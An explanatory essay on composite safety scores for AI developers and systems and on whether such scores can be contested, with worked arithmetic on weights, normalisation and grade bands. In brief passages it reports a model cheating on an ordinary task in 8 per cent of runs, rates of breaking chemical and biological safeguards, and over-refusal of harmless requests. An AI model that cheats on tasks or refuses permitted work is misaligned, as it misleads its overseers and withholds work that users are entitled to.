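# Contesting composite safety scores for AI developers and systems

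## What composite safety scores for AI are

A composite safety score for AI is one number or grade that an organisation calculates from several separate findings to express how safely an AI company behaves or how safe one of its systems is. Credit bureaus have long reduced a borrower's payment history to one figure, and publishers of university league tables do much the same with staff numbers, citations and surveys. Nonprofits, academics and commercial testing firms began scoring AI safety this way only in the past few years.

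The rater is the organisation that produces the score, and the rated party is the company or system that receives it. A score can be mistaken, or it can rest on choices that another competent rater would have made differently. In either case, it matters whether the rated party, a competitor or an ordinary reader can challenge it. How hard a challenge is depends a good deal on what went into the score.

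### A score for an invented company

A rater might score an invented developer, Northmere AI, on three indicators, which are the measured or judged items that feed a composite score. Outside experts tested 38 per cent of Northmere's models before release, so it gets 38 on the first. A specialist gives its published safety policy 70 out of 100. The rater then sends its chatbot 100 harmful requests, and it refuses 95. The first figure comes from a count, the second from an opinion and the third from a test. They look comparable only because the rater chose to put them all on a scale from 0 to 100.

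The rater thinks outside testing matters most and gives it a weight of 50 per cent, with 30 per cent for the policy and 20 per cent for the refusals. A weight is the share of influence that an indicator, or a group of indicators, has in the total. Next comes the aggregation rule, the formula that combines the indicators. Here it is a weighted average:

0.5 × 38 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 19 + 21 + 19 = 59

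Finally, the rater converts the number into a letter using grade bands, which are ranges of numbers that share one label. Suppose 80 and above is an A, 60 to 79 a B, 40 to 59 a C, and anything lower a D. Northmere gets a C, one point short of a B. With equal weights it would have scored about 68 and received a B. Taking the worst value, which is defensible where one weak spot can cause the damage, would have given it 38 and a D. A reader who sees only the C also cannot tell Northmere from a company that scored 59 on all three indicators, although the two have different problems.

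### Scores of developers and scores of systems

Northmere's testing record and policy are evidence about the company, and the refusals about its product. Most real raters assess either mainly companies or mainly products.

A developer score rates a company's conduct, based on its published policies, its governance and how much it discloses. Raters work from documents, news reports and questionnaires, so they depend heavily on what the company chooses to reveal. A system score rates how a model behaves when tested. Raters give the model questions or tasks and mark its responses, so they don't have to rely on the company's claims, but the score covers only the behaviour that those tests bring out.

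The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broad safety score for AI developers twice a year. Its staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts turn the evidence into letter grades, which the institute averages. In the July edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

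SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, has a narrower rating that covers developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which they set out how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks for SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. SaferAI updated its ranking again in July 2026.

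The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, rates disclosure, not safety. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they tell the public about their data, computing power, models and users. A company that openly described reckless conduct could in principle score well. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), IBM came first with 95, against an average of about 41. Anthropic, first in the other two rankings, was in the middle group.

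Among the system scores, the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index follows European law most closely. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, ran 18 models through 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They grouped the results under the four risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control. Anthropic's models came first with 73.5 out of 100, a B+ on a fifteen-grade scale.

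Artificial Analysis, a company that earns its income by benchmarking AI models, launched the newest of these scores on 1 December 2026. Its Safety Index, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), ranks models on five evaluations. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. The company updates the ranking as new models appear. It deliberately left out bias, manipulation and data privacy because, it says, the right response in those areas depends on judgement or context.

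Even the direction of the scale varies. The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, averages six tests into a Risk Index from 0 to 100. Lower is safer on this index, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, so a score of 20 is good there but close to the bottom on the EuroSafeAI list.

The Future of Life Institute and EuroSafeAI cover the same nine companies, so readers can compare a developer score with a system score.

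| Company | Future of Life Institute: conduct of the developer | Emmerson and colleagues: behaviour of its models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, C+ (2.66) | 1st, B+ (73.5) |
| OpenAI | 2nd, C (2.28) | 2nd, B (67.5) |
| Google DeepMind / Google | 3rd, C (2.01) | 5th, C (50.9) |
| Meta | 4th, D+ (1.32) | 7th, D+ (33.9) |
| Z.ai | 5th, D- (0.88) | 4th, C+ (59.3) |
| Alibaba | 6th, D- (0.87) | 6th, C (48.3) |
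| xAI | 7th, F (0.65) | 3rd, C+ (59.6) |
| DeepSeek | 8th, F (0.47) | 8th, D (31.6) |
| Mistral | 9th, F (0.33) | 9th, F+ (17.9) |

The two rankings agree on the top two and the bottom two, but they differ on xAI, which fails as a developer and comes third on the behaviour of its models. Both raters may be right. The institute's panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, while in EuroSafeAI's tests on cyberattacks xAI's models did better than any others except Anthropic's. Anyone who writes that xAI has a good or bad "safety score" therefore has to say which score, and xAI would need quite different evidence to contest each one.

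The two sorts of score overlap in practice. The institute's area for current harms includes results from four sets of safety benchmarks, including the Center for AI Safety's, so a company's grade partly reflects how its models behave. EuroSafeAI's figure for a company, meanwhile, summarises results for whichever of that company's models the team tested.

### Why raters compress their findings

The most obvious reason to publish composite scores is that very few people will read the full assessments, and a percentage for each company helps readers decide where to start. Stelling and colleagues, for example, published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of 780 company-criterion pairs. The Future of Life Institute likewise says it wants a comparable picture in a format that both general readers and specialists can use.

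Raters can also combine few or none of their results. The security company Gray Swan reports 17 benchmarks separately for each model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to its page on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a single attempt has a 5.7 per cent chance of breaking the safeguards against chemical weapons misuse and a 6.2 per cent chance of breaking those against biological weapons misuse, and the model cheated on an ordinary task in 8.0 per cent of runs. These figures are more informative than a B or a C. However, readers have to decide for themselves whether a model is safer if its safeguards break less often but it cheats more, and most would rather have someone else decide.

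A composite can be the honest choice when the separate figures would mislead on their own. Artificial Analysis points out that a model that refused everything would rank first on refusing harmful requests, so the company also has to count how models respond to harmless ones.

Raters also want to follow companies over time, which is partly why the institute kept 35 of its earlier indicators for the 2026 edition. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from the team rewriting many of the indicators before the 2025 edition. Raters also want to press companies to improve. Stelling and colleagues expect public assessment to do this because companies care about their reputations, and a company's place in a ranking reaches more people than a paragraph about its risk thresholds.

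Readers find it harder to see what a composite score leaves out than what it tells them. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard and then complete a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, so the true gap could well be wider.

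### Who uses the scores

Journalists are the most visible users. The Future of Life Institute's website lists The New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters among the outlets that covered the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the July 2026 edition as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative in place. A year earlier, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) drew a similar conclusion from SaferAI's ratings.

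Policymakers have used at least one score more directly. According to Wan and colleagues, the first edition of their transparency index influenced the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. They are judging the influence of their own work, but the similarity between the bill's title and the index's name makes the claim about the bill plausible. The rated companies also responded, with fourteen writing reports on their practices for the second edition and making new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators.

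The evidence on buyers is thinner. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported the July grades to IT professionals and technology buyers. Artificial Analysis says it wants to help users and decision-makers choose models. NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote the list of risks behind its index, and NVIDIA presents the index as a way for teams to check that stronger safeguards preserve useful behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). These sources show that scores are offered to buyers, but not whether buyers use them. Stelling and colleagues likewise name investors among those who could use their ratings to assess exposure to AI risk, but this does not show that investors have done so.

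Raters also use one another's work. The Future of Life Institute takes the indicators for its safety frameworks area from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel assigns the grades. EuroSafeAI's dashboard lets visitors adjust a safety score for how capable a model is, with a capability figure from Artificial Analysis. A mistake in one score can therefore carry over into another whose readers have never heard of the first.

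### What a wrong or arbitrary score costs

Errors in news coverage reach people who will never open the underlying table. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, placed DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth in the July ranking, but the institute's table has Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth.

Policymakers risk turning a rater's choice into a legal duty. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. An official who relied on a rating that misread one of these frameworks could pursue a company that had complied or overlook one that had not.

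An accurate score can still mislead the people who use it. Someone choosing a model to screen job applicants would learn nothing about bias from the Artificial Analysis index. An investor might read a failing grade as a warning of lawsuits, but part of the grade reflects something that matters much less to investors. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether the company filled in the institute's own questionnaire, which Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

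The rated companies have the most at stake, since their reputation affects whom they can hire and how regulators treat them. Mistral, which ranked last, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, which it releases for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026 on a score of 2.28, and the published results are consistent with a C+ starting at 2.3. The overall score is the average of six areas, so OpenAI would have kept its C+ with about 0.12 more in any one area, which is less than the 0.3 step from a C to a C+. Google DeepMind, at 2.01, kept its C by a hundredth of a point.

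## What it means to contest a score, and why complexity might prevent it

When margins are as thin as they were in July, one corrected judgement could move a company up or down a letter grade. Whether anyone could get a judgement corrected depends on the grade's contestability, which is the practical ability to challenge a score, get a reasoned answer and have the score changed if the challenge is right.

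Most writing on contestability concerns automated decisions about individuals, such as refusing a loan or cutting a disability benefit. A rater that gives a company a C does not deny it a service or benefit, and unlike a public authority, the rater generally does not owe the company a hearing. The legal rights discussed in this literature therefore apply poorly to AI safety scores, but its analysis of what makes a challenge work is much more useful.

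### What a challenge needs

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on the ethics of AI. The contributors disagreed on whether contestability matters for its own sake or only as a means to fairness and accountability, but they described much the same procedure. The person affected by a decision learns of it and of the possibility of challenging it, gets an explanation, has a clear way to ask for a review, and receives a new decision at the end. For a composite score, this procedure has six parts: notice, reasons, access to evidence, a route for the challenge, a decision by someone independent, and a remedy.

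*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, examined American agencies that had automated decisions about welfare, child support and air travel. Citron argued that adequate notice tells people what issues the agency will decide, on what evidence and by what process. By that standard, Northmere AI, the invented developer with a score of 59, would need to know its rater's three indicators and how the rater was marking each one.

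Reasons explain the particular result. If the rater tells Northmere only that its policy earned 70 out of 100, Northmere cannot tell what to dispute. "The policy lost 20 points because it sets no threshold for halting development" would be a reason. Northmere also needs the evidence, since it cannot check the 38 per cent figure without the rater's list of the models that outside experts tested. Citron found that some benefits systems kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each step) for reviewers to examine.

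The process for making a challenge can fail in mundane ways. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision to remove content or restrict an account. Many had received no instructions on how to appeal, and some complained that they never got an answer.

Citron points out that even an independent hearing officer may trust the computer too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Citron would train officers to expect mistakes from automated systems and require them to state exactly which computer-generated findings they relied on. Independence is a more obvious problem when a rater's staff review a grade that their own organisation has already announced. Several of the Australian submissions noted, however, that internal review lets the body that made the decision reverse it at once.

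Remedying a wrong score starts with correcting the number. The correction should also reach the people who used the wrong score, including journalists and any other rater that built it into its own index, because updating a web page does little for a company whose old grade is still circulating.

A rater that offers all six parts still has to decide how firmly to commit itself. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions alongside general regulation. They classify contestation systems in two ways, summarised by Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui (2025) in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*. A contestation rule fixes details such as deadlines in advance, while a contestation standard gives people only a general right to object. A procedural system sets out how to object, and a substantive one also sets out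 the grounds on which an objection succeeds. A rater that gives companies ten working days to comment on a draft, but promises nothing about what it will do with the comments, has a procedural rule. Under that rule, Northmere would know when to object but not what grounds would make its objection succeed.

Challenges can also come before any score exists. Marco Almada, whose work Hirsbrunner and colleagues discuss, wants systems to be contestable by design, so that people can dispute the assumptions and choices at each stage of development. A rater could do this by inviting objections to its list of indicators before it collects any evidence. A reply is the rated party's chance to correct or answer a draft score before publication. It comes later, but still early enough to keep a mistake out of the news.

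### Why openness is not enough

Suppose a rater publishes every input, every weight and the formula, with a clear note on why each company got its grade, but its founder dismisses every objection. The score is transparent because the rater has disclosed how it works, explainable because a reader can understand why it came out as it did, and recomputable because an outsider can calculate it again from the published inputs and rules. But it is not contestable, because nothing obliges the founder to act when an outsider finds a wrong input. The outsider can only publicise the error and hope to embarrass the founder into correcting it.

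An exam board might keep its questions, marking scheme and scripts sealed, but let a candidate who doubts her mark ask for a second examiner, who had no part in the first marking and whose mark replaces the old one. She can then challenge her mark successfully even though she cannot see the script or the scheme, or recompute the mark herself. But she cannot argue that a question was unfair or the pass mark too high, because the second examiner only marks. Most scores are probably like this, open to challenge in some respects but not in others.

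In interviews for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, participants linked explainability to understanding how a system works and who is responsible for it, and contestability to pushing back, whether in court or through a mediator or ombudsperson. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that the usual requirements for explainable AI do not oblige anyone to correct a system once a fault is found.

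A rater can also disclose the wrong kind of information. *Contesting Automated Decisions* (2018) argues that a challenger needs the norms behind a decision as well as the algorithm. Northmere's rater could publish its 50 per cent weight for outside testing, but Northmere would still have no grounds to dispute it until it learned why the rater chose 50. Bayamlıoğlu (2022), in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, treats the right to contest as the regulation's core protection and works out from it what people need to know. Starting from the right to contest makes sense for raters too, because it keeps them from publishing a lot of information that no challenger can use.

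Accountability is also different from contestability. A rater is accountable if someone can make it answer for its work, but that might be a funder or a board with no interest in Northmere's grade. The rater's board could dismiss the director over a careless edition and leave every score in it unchanged. Conversely, the exam board could correct hundreds of marks on request without anyone asking why its examiners make so many mistakes.

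### A composite score for contestability

In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) tried to measure contestability with a composite score. Their Contestability Assessment Score runs from 0 to 1 and combines eight properties of an AI system. Explainability has a weight of 0.30. Openness to contestation, traceability and built-in safeguards have 0.12 each, adaptivity and auditing 0.10 each, and ease of contestation and quality of explanations 0.07 each. The assessor divides each raw mark by its maximum, multiplies the result by the property's weight and adds up the products.

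In a weighted sum, high marks on one property can offset low marks on another. A system that let nobody contest anything would get zero for openness and zero for ease of contestation, losing 0.12 and 0.07. With full marks elsewhere, it would still score 0.81, well above the initial scores of the three systems in the case studies, a hospital X-ray tool (0.551), a bank's loan system (0.44) and a news recommender (about 0.32). Moreira and colleagues weight explainability most heavily because they think other properties depend on it. They may be right, but even if people need explanations to contest a decision, explanations don't partly make up for being unable to contest it.

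They also published their marks, weights and formula, so anyone can redo the sums. The eight rows for the loan system add up to 0.513, not the published 0.44. The rows for two improved versions of that system add up to 0.801 and 0.96, but the published totals are 0.62 and 0.85. In the X-ray case, one improved version has a mark of 1 out of 2 for openness but receives the full 0.12. With half credit, its total would fall from 0.927 to 0.867.

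These slips do not damage the case for contestability, and a reader with a calculator can find them in a few minutes. But the arithmetic shows only that the rows and the total disagree, not which is wrong. The mark for openness could be a misprint for 2. To settle it, somebody has to ask Moreira and colleagues and get an answer.

### Who may object, and to what

Lyons and colleagues found that any contestation scheme must first settle, among other things, what people can contest and who can contest it. Objections to a composite score can target at least five different things, and they call for different evidence.

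| What the objection concerns | An example from Northmere's score | What the objector has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The rater overlooked a model that outside experts had tested | A record of the test |
| A measurement | The rater counted some polite refusals as harmful answers | The chatbot's answers and the marks they received |
| The choice of indicators | No indicator covers how Northmere protects its models from theft | An argument that safety includes such protection |
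| The weights | Outside testing counts for half of the total | A case for other weights, and their effect on the grade |
| The use of the score | A hospital buys the chatbot on the strength of its grade | What the score covers, and what the hospital needs |

The rated party is usually best placed to contest facts, because it has the records, but it has no reason to report a mistake in its favour. Citron describes the same imbalance in the American "No Fly" list. Officials would probably investigate the matching software if a terrorist got through, but not if it flagged a four-year-old, and Citron warns that correcting only one type of error builds bias into the system. If only rated companies can appeal against a safety score, raters will hear about errors that lower grades but rarely about errors that raise them, and grades would drift upwards over several editions.

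A rival has the opposite incentive and usually the expertise to act on it. But it can't see the other company's records, so it will be better at contesting weights and indicators than facts. It may also prefer weights that suit it, though the rater can judge its argument separately from its motive.

Users mostly have a stake in what the score covers and how others use it. A person harmed by a highly rated system has the strongest grievance but is in the weakest position to contest the score, since the complaint is really against the company and the rater can reply that it never tested for that harm. Several of the Australian submissions proposed letting groups, lawyers or public bodies act for such people, and Victoria's privacy commissioner wanted to let people object even if they might be affected only in future. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further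 and calls for group rights to contest AI systems. None of these proposals concerned safety scores, but letting groups contest scores would be useful too. One user's bad experience proves little about a model, but a rater should look at 300 similar reports from a consumer organisation.

### The argument from complexity

The argument from complexity is the claim that a score too complex to trace back to its inputs cannot be effectively challenged. It has three premises:

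1. An effective challenge must show an error, or an unjustified choice, that changed the result.
2. Showing this requires tracing the result back to its inputs.
3. Complexity makes the tracing infeasible for most challengers.

If all three hold, most people cannot effectively challenge a complex score, even when the rater is honest, publishes everything and runs a fair appeals procedure. The argument is worth taking seriously because it would mean that all six parts of a good challenge can be in place and still not help most people.

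Northmere's score shows why the argument is appealing. If outsiders tested 40 per cent of its models rather than 38, the total rises from 59 to 60 and Northmere gets a B. If the chatbot refused 97 harmful requests rather than 95, the total rises only to 59.4 and the C stands. The two mistakes are the same size, but only the first changes the grade, and nobody can tell that without following the numbers through. This takes a minute with three indicators, but it is harder with 65 criteria or 1,188 test items, particularly when a person or a machine has to judge each one.

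### Whether a challenger must show an error

Some people object that a score is unsuitable for a particular use or developer, without claiming that it contains an error. A job applicant might object that an employer chose a screening model by its place in the Artificial Analysis index, which leaves out bias. Mistral has complained that the Future of Life Institute's framework does not suit its way of developing models. Complexity hardly affects these objections, since their merits would be the same against a score with two indicators.

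An objector can also accept the calculation and present evidence that it left out. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call this overruling evidence. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and a version history. She doesn't need to know how the detection software works, because the new evidence outweighs its result. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports on a workshop about government use of AI, recommends that people always be able to present relevant factors that the automated process did not take into account. By the same reasoning, Northmere should be able to show the rater a safety measure that none of the three indicators captures.

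The argument assumes that the challenger bears the burden of proof, but a scheme can put it on the rater. Hirsbrunner and colleagues think the operator of an AI system should have to demonstrate that a contested decision was fair. The Australian submissions contain a milder claim, that the "onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims". Under such a scheme, Northmere would only need to raise a reasonable doubt about the 38 per cent, and the rater, which has the working papers, would do the tracing. A candidate in the sealed exam has to show even less, only that they want a second marking.

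Someone who finds the argument convincing has two replies. First, objections to a score's purpose or use do not change the score. The employer may stop relying on the index, but the model keeps its rank, and a company that wants a different grade must still find something wrong with the one it has. Second, shifting the burden of proof requires someone with the authority to shift it, and most private raters have no such authority above them. Shifting the burden could also overwhelm the raters. Some of the Australian contributors worried that too many objections would clog the whole process, and Adobe argued that internal reviews would weigh heavily on small businesses. Many AI raters are small nonprofits, and the companies they rate are among the richest in the world.

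### Whether showing an error requires tracing

A person can learn a lot about a calculation by changing the inputs and seeing how the result changes. Suppose Northmere's rater kept its weights secret but offered an online calculator. If Northmere raises only the outside-testing figure, from 38 to 48, the total goes from 59 to 64, so that weight is 0.5. If it raises the policy mark alone, from 70 to 80, the total goes from 59 to 62, so that weight is 0.3. That leaves 0.2 for refusals. A weighted average of 65 criteria would take at most 65 such changes, which a short program could make in seconds.

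Other formulas are harder to work out. If the rater used the worst value as the score, Northmere could raise its policy mark or its refusals by any amount without changing the score, because its testing figure of 38 would still be the worst. Northmere would have to guess the rule and then try inputs that could prove the guess wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something like the calculator for automated decisions. Under what they call what-if access, people may run a limited set of inputs of their own choosing through the model. This works well for contesting factual mistakes. If an applicant can prove that the bank recorded her income wrongly, and sees that the right figure would get her the loan, the bank can reject her case only by doubting its own model.

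Explaining a single decision works less well for contesting a flaw in the model itself. Several tools explain a decision by examining how the model treats similar cases. A counterfactual explanation finds the most similar case with a different outcome, LIME estimates which way each input pushes the result in nearby cases, and Anchors looks for conditions that are enough to determine the outcome. Suppose one of them shows that a loan applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. She may find this absurd and conclude that the model is broken. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that, even if her intuition about loans is right, the conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. Since most models are wrong somewhere, the bank can fairly answer that it may still have been right to refuse her.

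Their most interesting alternative needs no view inside the model at all. Developers can usually train many models that perform equally well overall and still disagree about particular people. Imagine 100 such credit models, 70 of which refuse the applicant while 30 accept her. Given what the bank knows about her, one of the two decisions is the right one. If it is refusal, 30 models are wrong, and if it is acceptance, 70 are. Either way at least 30 per cent are wrong, so a bank that picked its model arbitrarily from this set has at least a 30 per cent chance of having misjudged her. In general:

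chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share that accept and the share that refuse

This also happens with composite scores. Northmere gets a C under its rater's weights, a B under equal weights and a D if only the worst value counts, and it can show this without finding a mistake in the score. But disagreement doesn't imply error here as it does with loans, because a loan applicant will either repay or not, whereas no fact about Northmere makes one set of weights the true one. The disagreement shows that the grade depended on the rater's choice. The rater ought to answer whether that choice was justified, since tracing how the score was calculated can't settle it.

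Those who run a scoring system can do some of the probing themselves. Citron proposes that agencies run test suites, sets of invented cases with known right answers, before a system starts and whenever its rules change. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for accuracy and fairness, and that individuals should be able to challenge scores that put them in the wrong category. A rater could score an invented company with an excellent record. If the company got a D, the rater would know something was wrong before anyone complained. These tests find faults in the method, though, so a company whose policy document was misread would still have to check its own entry.

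### Whether tracing is out of reach

People may call a score "opaque" for any of three reasons, which Burrell (2016) separates in *How the machine thinks*. A company or state may deliberately keep the method secret. The method may be public, but most people may lack the technical knowledge to read it. Or the method may use machine learning on such a scale that even a specialist with full access struggles to explain a given result. Disclosure removes secrecy, and a hired specialist can make up for a lack of skill. Neither helps much with machine learning at scale, so the argument that complexity prevents people from contesting a score is strongest there.

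Much of the apparent complexity of AI safety scores is just length. SaferAI's rating of safety frameworks has 780 entries, but a company contesting its own score has to check only 65 of them, which would probably take one informed employee a few days. EuroSafeAI tested 18 models on 1,188 items. At a minute per answer, one person could check one model in about 20 hours and all 18 in about 356 hours, or nine working weeks. Checking one model is a manageable task for a company, and checking all 18 is a large but feasible project for a university team. Software can add up the results almost instantly.

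Citron's argument about cost strengthens this objection. American courts decide how much procedure a person deserves partly by weighing the cost of extra safeguards against their benefit in a single case. Experts who can decipher a computer system are expensive, so an individual claimant will usually lose that comparison. Suppose an expert charges $40,000 to find a fault that cost 500 people $2,000 each. The fee is far more than one claimant's loss but far less than the total loss of $1 million. Once programmers have corrected the fault, every later case also benefits at almost no extra cost, so Citron would count all the cases together. Similarly, if OpenAI paid for an audit of the formula behind the AI Safety Index, a correction would benefit all nine companies and every reader.

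This reduction in work lasts only until the method changes. Raters rewrite indicators between editions and add new models to their rankings, and each change requires some further checking. A challenger who finishes after the next edition appears may successfully contest a score that people no longer use.

The burden of tracing a score also falls unevenly. In the welfare cases that worried Citron, the person with the least money had to decipher the system. The companies that receive safety scores employ thousands of engineers, so if one fails to trace its grade, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason. Tracing seems more plausibly infeasible for users and injured people, who could only rely on a journalist, a university or a consumer group to do it for them. Whether that is good enough depends on how often these groups take up the work and whether the rater listens to them.

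Scores that rely on machine learning remain hard to contest. Some raters use an automated grader, an AI model that marks another model's answers, and a specialist can repeat its marking without learning why it gave a particular mark. Asking the grader for its reasons is of limited help. Moreira and colleagues warn in their questionnaire that such explanations resemble human ones but are generated without access to the reasoning inside the model. The Lawfare workshop concluded that advanced systems can be contestable, with difficulty, but that some techniques may be incompatible with contestability, and that governments should not use those techniques to make decisions about individuals. A rater could adopt the same policy and mark everything by rules that a person can follow. It would then have to mark chatbot answers with something as crude as a list of forbidden words, and its score might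 be easy to check but too crude to be useful.

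## Weights and formulas: what can be disputed in the arithmetic

The arithmetic is the easiest part of a composite score to check. The rater rescales each mark, multiplies it by a weight, adds it to other marks and turns the total into a letter grade. Anyone with the inputs and a spreadsheet can repeat these steps, even if nobody can explain why an automated grader marked a particular answer as harmful. Even when a rater applies its formula correctly, however, another reasonable formula might rank a different company first.

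### Three ways to combine the same marks

Call a company's marks x₁, x₂ and so on, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted arithmetic mean is the rule that gave the invented developer Northmere AI its 59:

arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weighted geometric mean raises each mark to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

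The worst-case rule ignores the weights and takes the lowest mark:

worst case = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Northmere has marks of 38, 70 and 95 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the three rules give it scores of 59, about 55 and 38.

The arithmetic and geometric means differ because they allow different amounts of compensation, which means letting a strong mark make up for a weak one. Under the arithmetic mean, the weights fix how many points on one measure make up for a point lost on another. If Northmere loses a point on outside testing, it can make up for it with 2.5 more points on refusals, however bad its testing record already is. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares a country with marks of 21, 1, 1 and 1 to one with marks of 6, 6, 6 and 6. With equal weights, both have an arithmetic mean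 of 6, but the geometric mean is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

The formula also affects what a rated party should do next. Suppose each country raises one of its lower marks by a point. Under the geometric mean, the lopsided country gains 19 per cent and the even one 4 per cent, so the lopsided country has good reason to work on its weaknesses. Under the arithmetic mean, both gain a quarter of a point, and the lopsided country would gain just as much by adding a point to its 21.

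In SaferAI's ratings, xAI scored 5 per cent on risk treatment, the measures a company says it will take to keep risks down, but 16 per cent overall. NVIDIA also scored 16 per cent overall, with four results that all lay between 11 and 23 per cent. Under the worst-case rule, xAI would share last place with Cohere.

The geometric mean and the worst-case rule are not obviously better. A geometric mean is zero if any of its inputs is zero. Seven of the twelve companies that SaferAI rated got zero on the involvement of internal auditors, so a geometric mean across all the individual criteria would give those seven an overall score of zero, whatever else their frameworks contained. The worst-case rule ignores every mark except the lowest.

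Someone who disputes the choice of formula therefore has to argue about the subject matter. The arithmetic mean assumes that each indicator contributes separately, so that no two make each other worse. The OECD handbook gives the counterexample of acidifying pollutants, which together damage plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. Weak safeguards and poor monitoring may interact in a similar way, since misuse that gets past the safeguards is also likely to go unnoticed. If a rater accepts that, it has a reason to limit how far a high score on one of those indicators can offset a low score on the other, and a company could not rebut this by pointing to a strong policy document.

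### Scales and letters

Before combining indicators, a rater has to put them on a common scale, a step called normalisation. A popular method is min-max, which sets the lowest company at 0 and the highest at 100 and places the rest in between:

normalised mark = 100 × (mark − lowest mark) / (highest mark − lowest mark)

Suppose Northmere has two rivals, which refuse 97 and 99 per cent of harmful requests. If the rater applies min-max scaling to the refusal rates, Northmere's 95 becomes 0 and its total falls from 59 to 40. If a fourth developer with a refusal rate of 85 per cent then joins the ranking, Northmere's 95 becomes 71 and its total rises to 54, although its own refusal rate has not changed. A rater can prevent this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, and a company whose score moves between editions should ask whether the rater did so.

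The main alternative, standardisation, subtracts the average from each mark and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the marks spread. It has the same weakness, because the average and the spread change whenever the group does. Some raters instead score everyone relative to the leader. The OECD handbook cautions that the leader's figure may be an unreliable outlier, which would distort everyone's mark.

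Grade bands discard information. Emmerson and colleagues use fifteen grades from F- to A+ in the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, and their published results fit fifteen equal bands of about 6.7 points. A score of 73.3 earns a B and 73.4 earns a B+. Anthropic's company score of 73.5 is therefore a B+ by a fifth of a point, but its two models have worst-case scores of 73.09 and 73.22, which would both be a B. Alibaba scores 48.3 as a company and 49.28 for the only one of its models that the team tested. With one model there is nothing to average across models, so the company and model figures must come from slightly different calculations or runs. The difference does not change Alibaba's grade, but it determines whether Anthropic gets a B or a B+.

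### Stated weights and real influence

An indicator with a weight of 25 per cent often doesn't have a quarter of the influence on a composite score, as Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) demonstrate on six well-known indices in *Ratings and rankings*. Suppose refusals have a weight of 20 per cent and all of Northmere's competitors refuse between 94 and 96 per cent of harmful requests. Refusals then barely affect anyone's rank, because they hardly distinguish one company from another.

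Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's influence by asking how much less the final scores would vary, on average, if every party had the same mark on that indicator:

influence = variance of the average score at each value of the indicator / total variance of the scores

If the score rises linearly with the indicator, the indicator's influence equals the square of the correlation between the two. An influence of 0 means that knowing the indicator's value does not help predict the final score, and an influence of 1 means that the indicator determines it.

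The paper's example is a dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to matter equally, and so weights each at one third. If the three are unrelated but publications vary much more between staff (a variance of 7, against 1 for the others), publications have an influence of 0.78. The paper prints 0.016 for each of the other two, but its own definition gives 0.11, which makes the three figures add up to 1, as they should for unrelated indicators. With either figure, the dean is ranking people mostly by publications.

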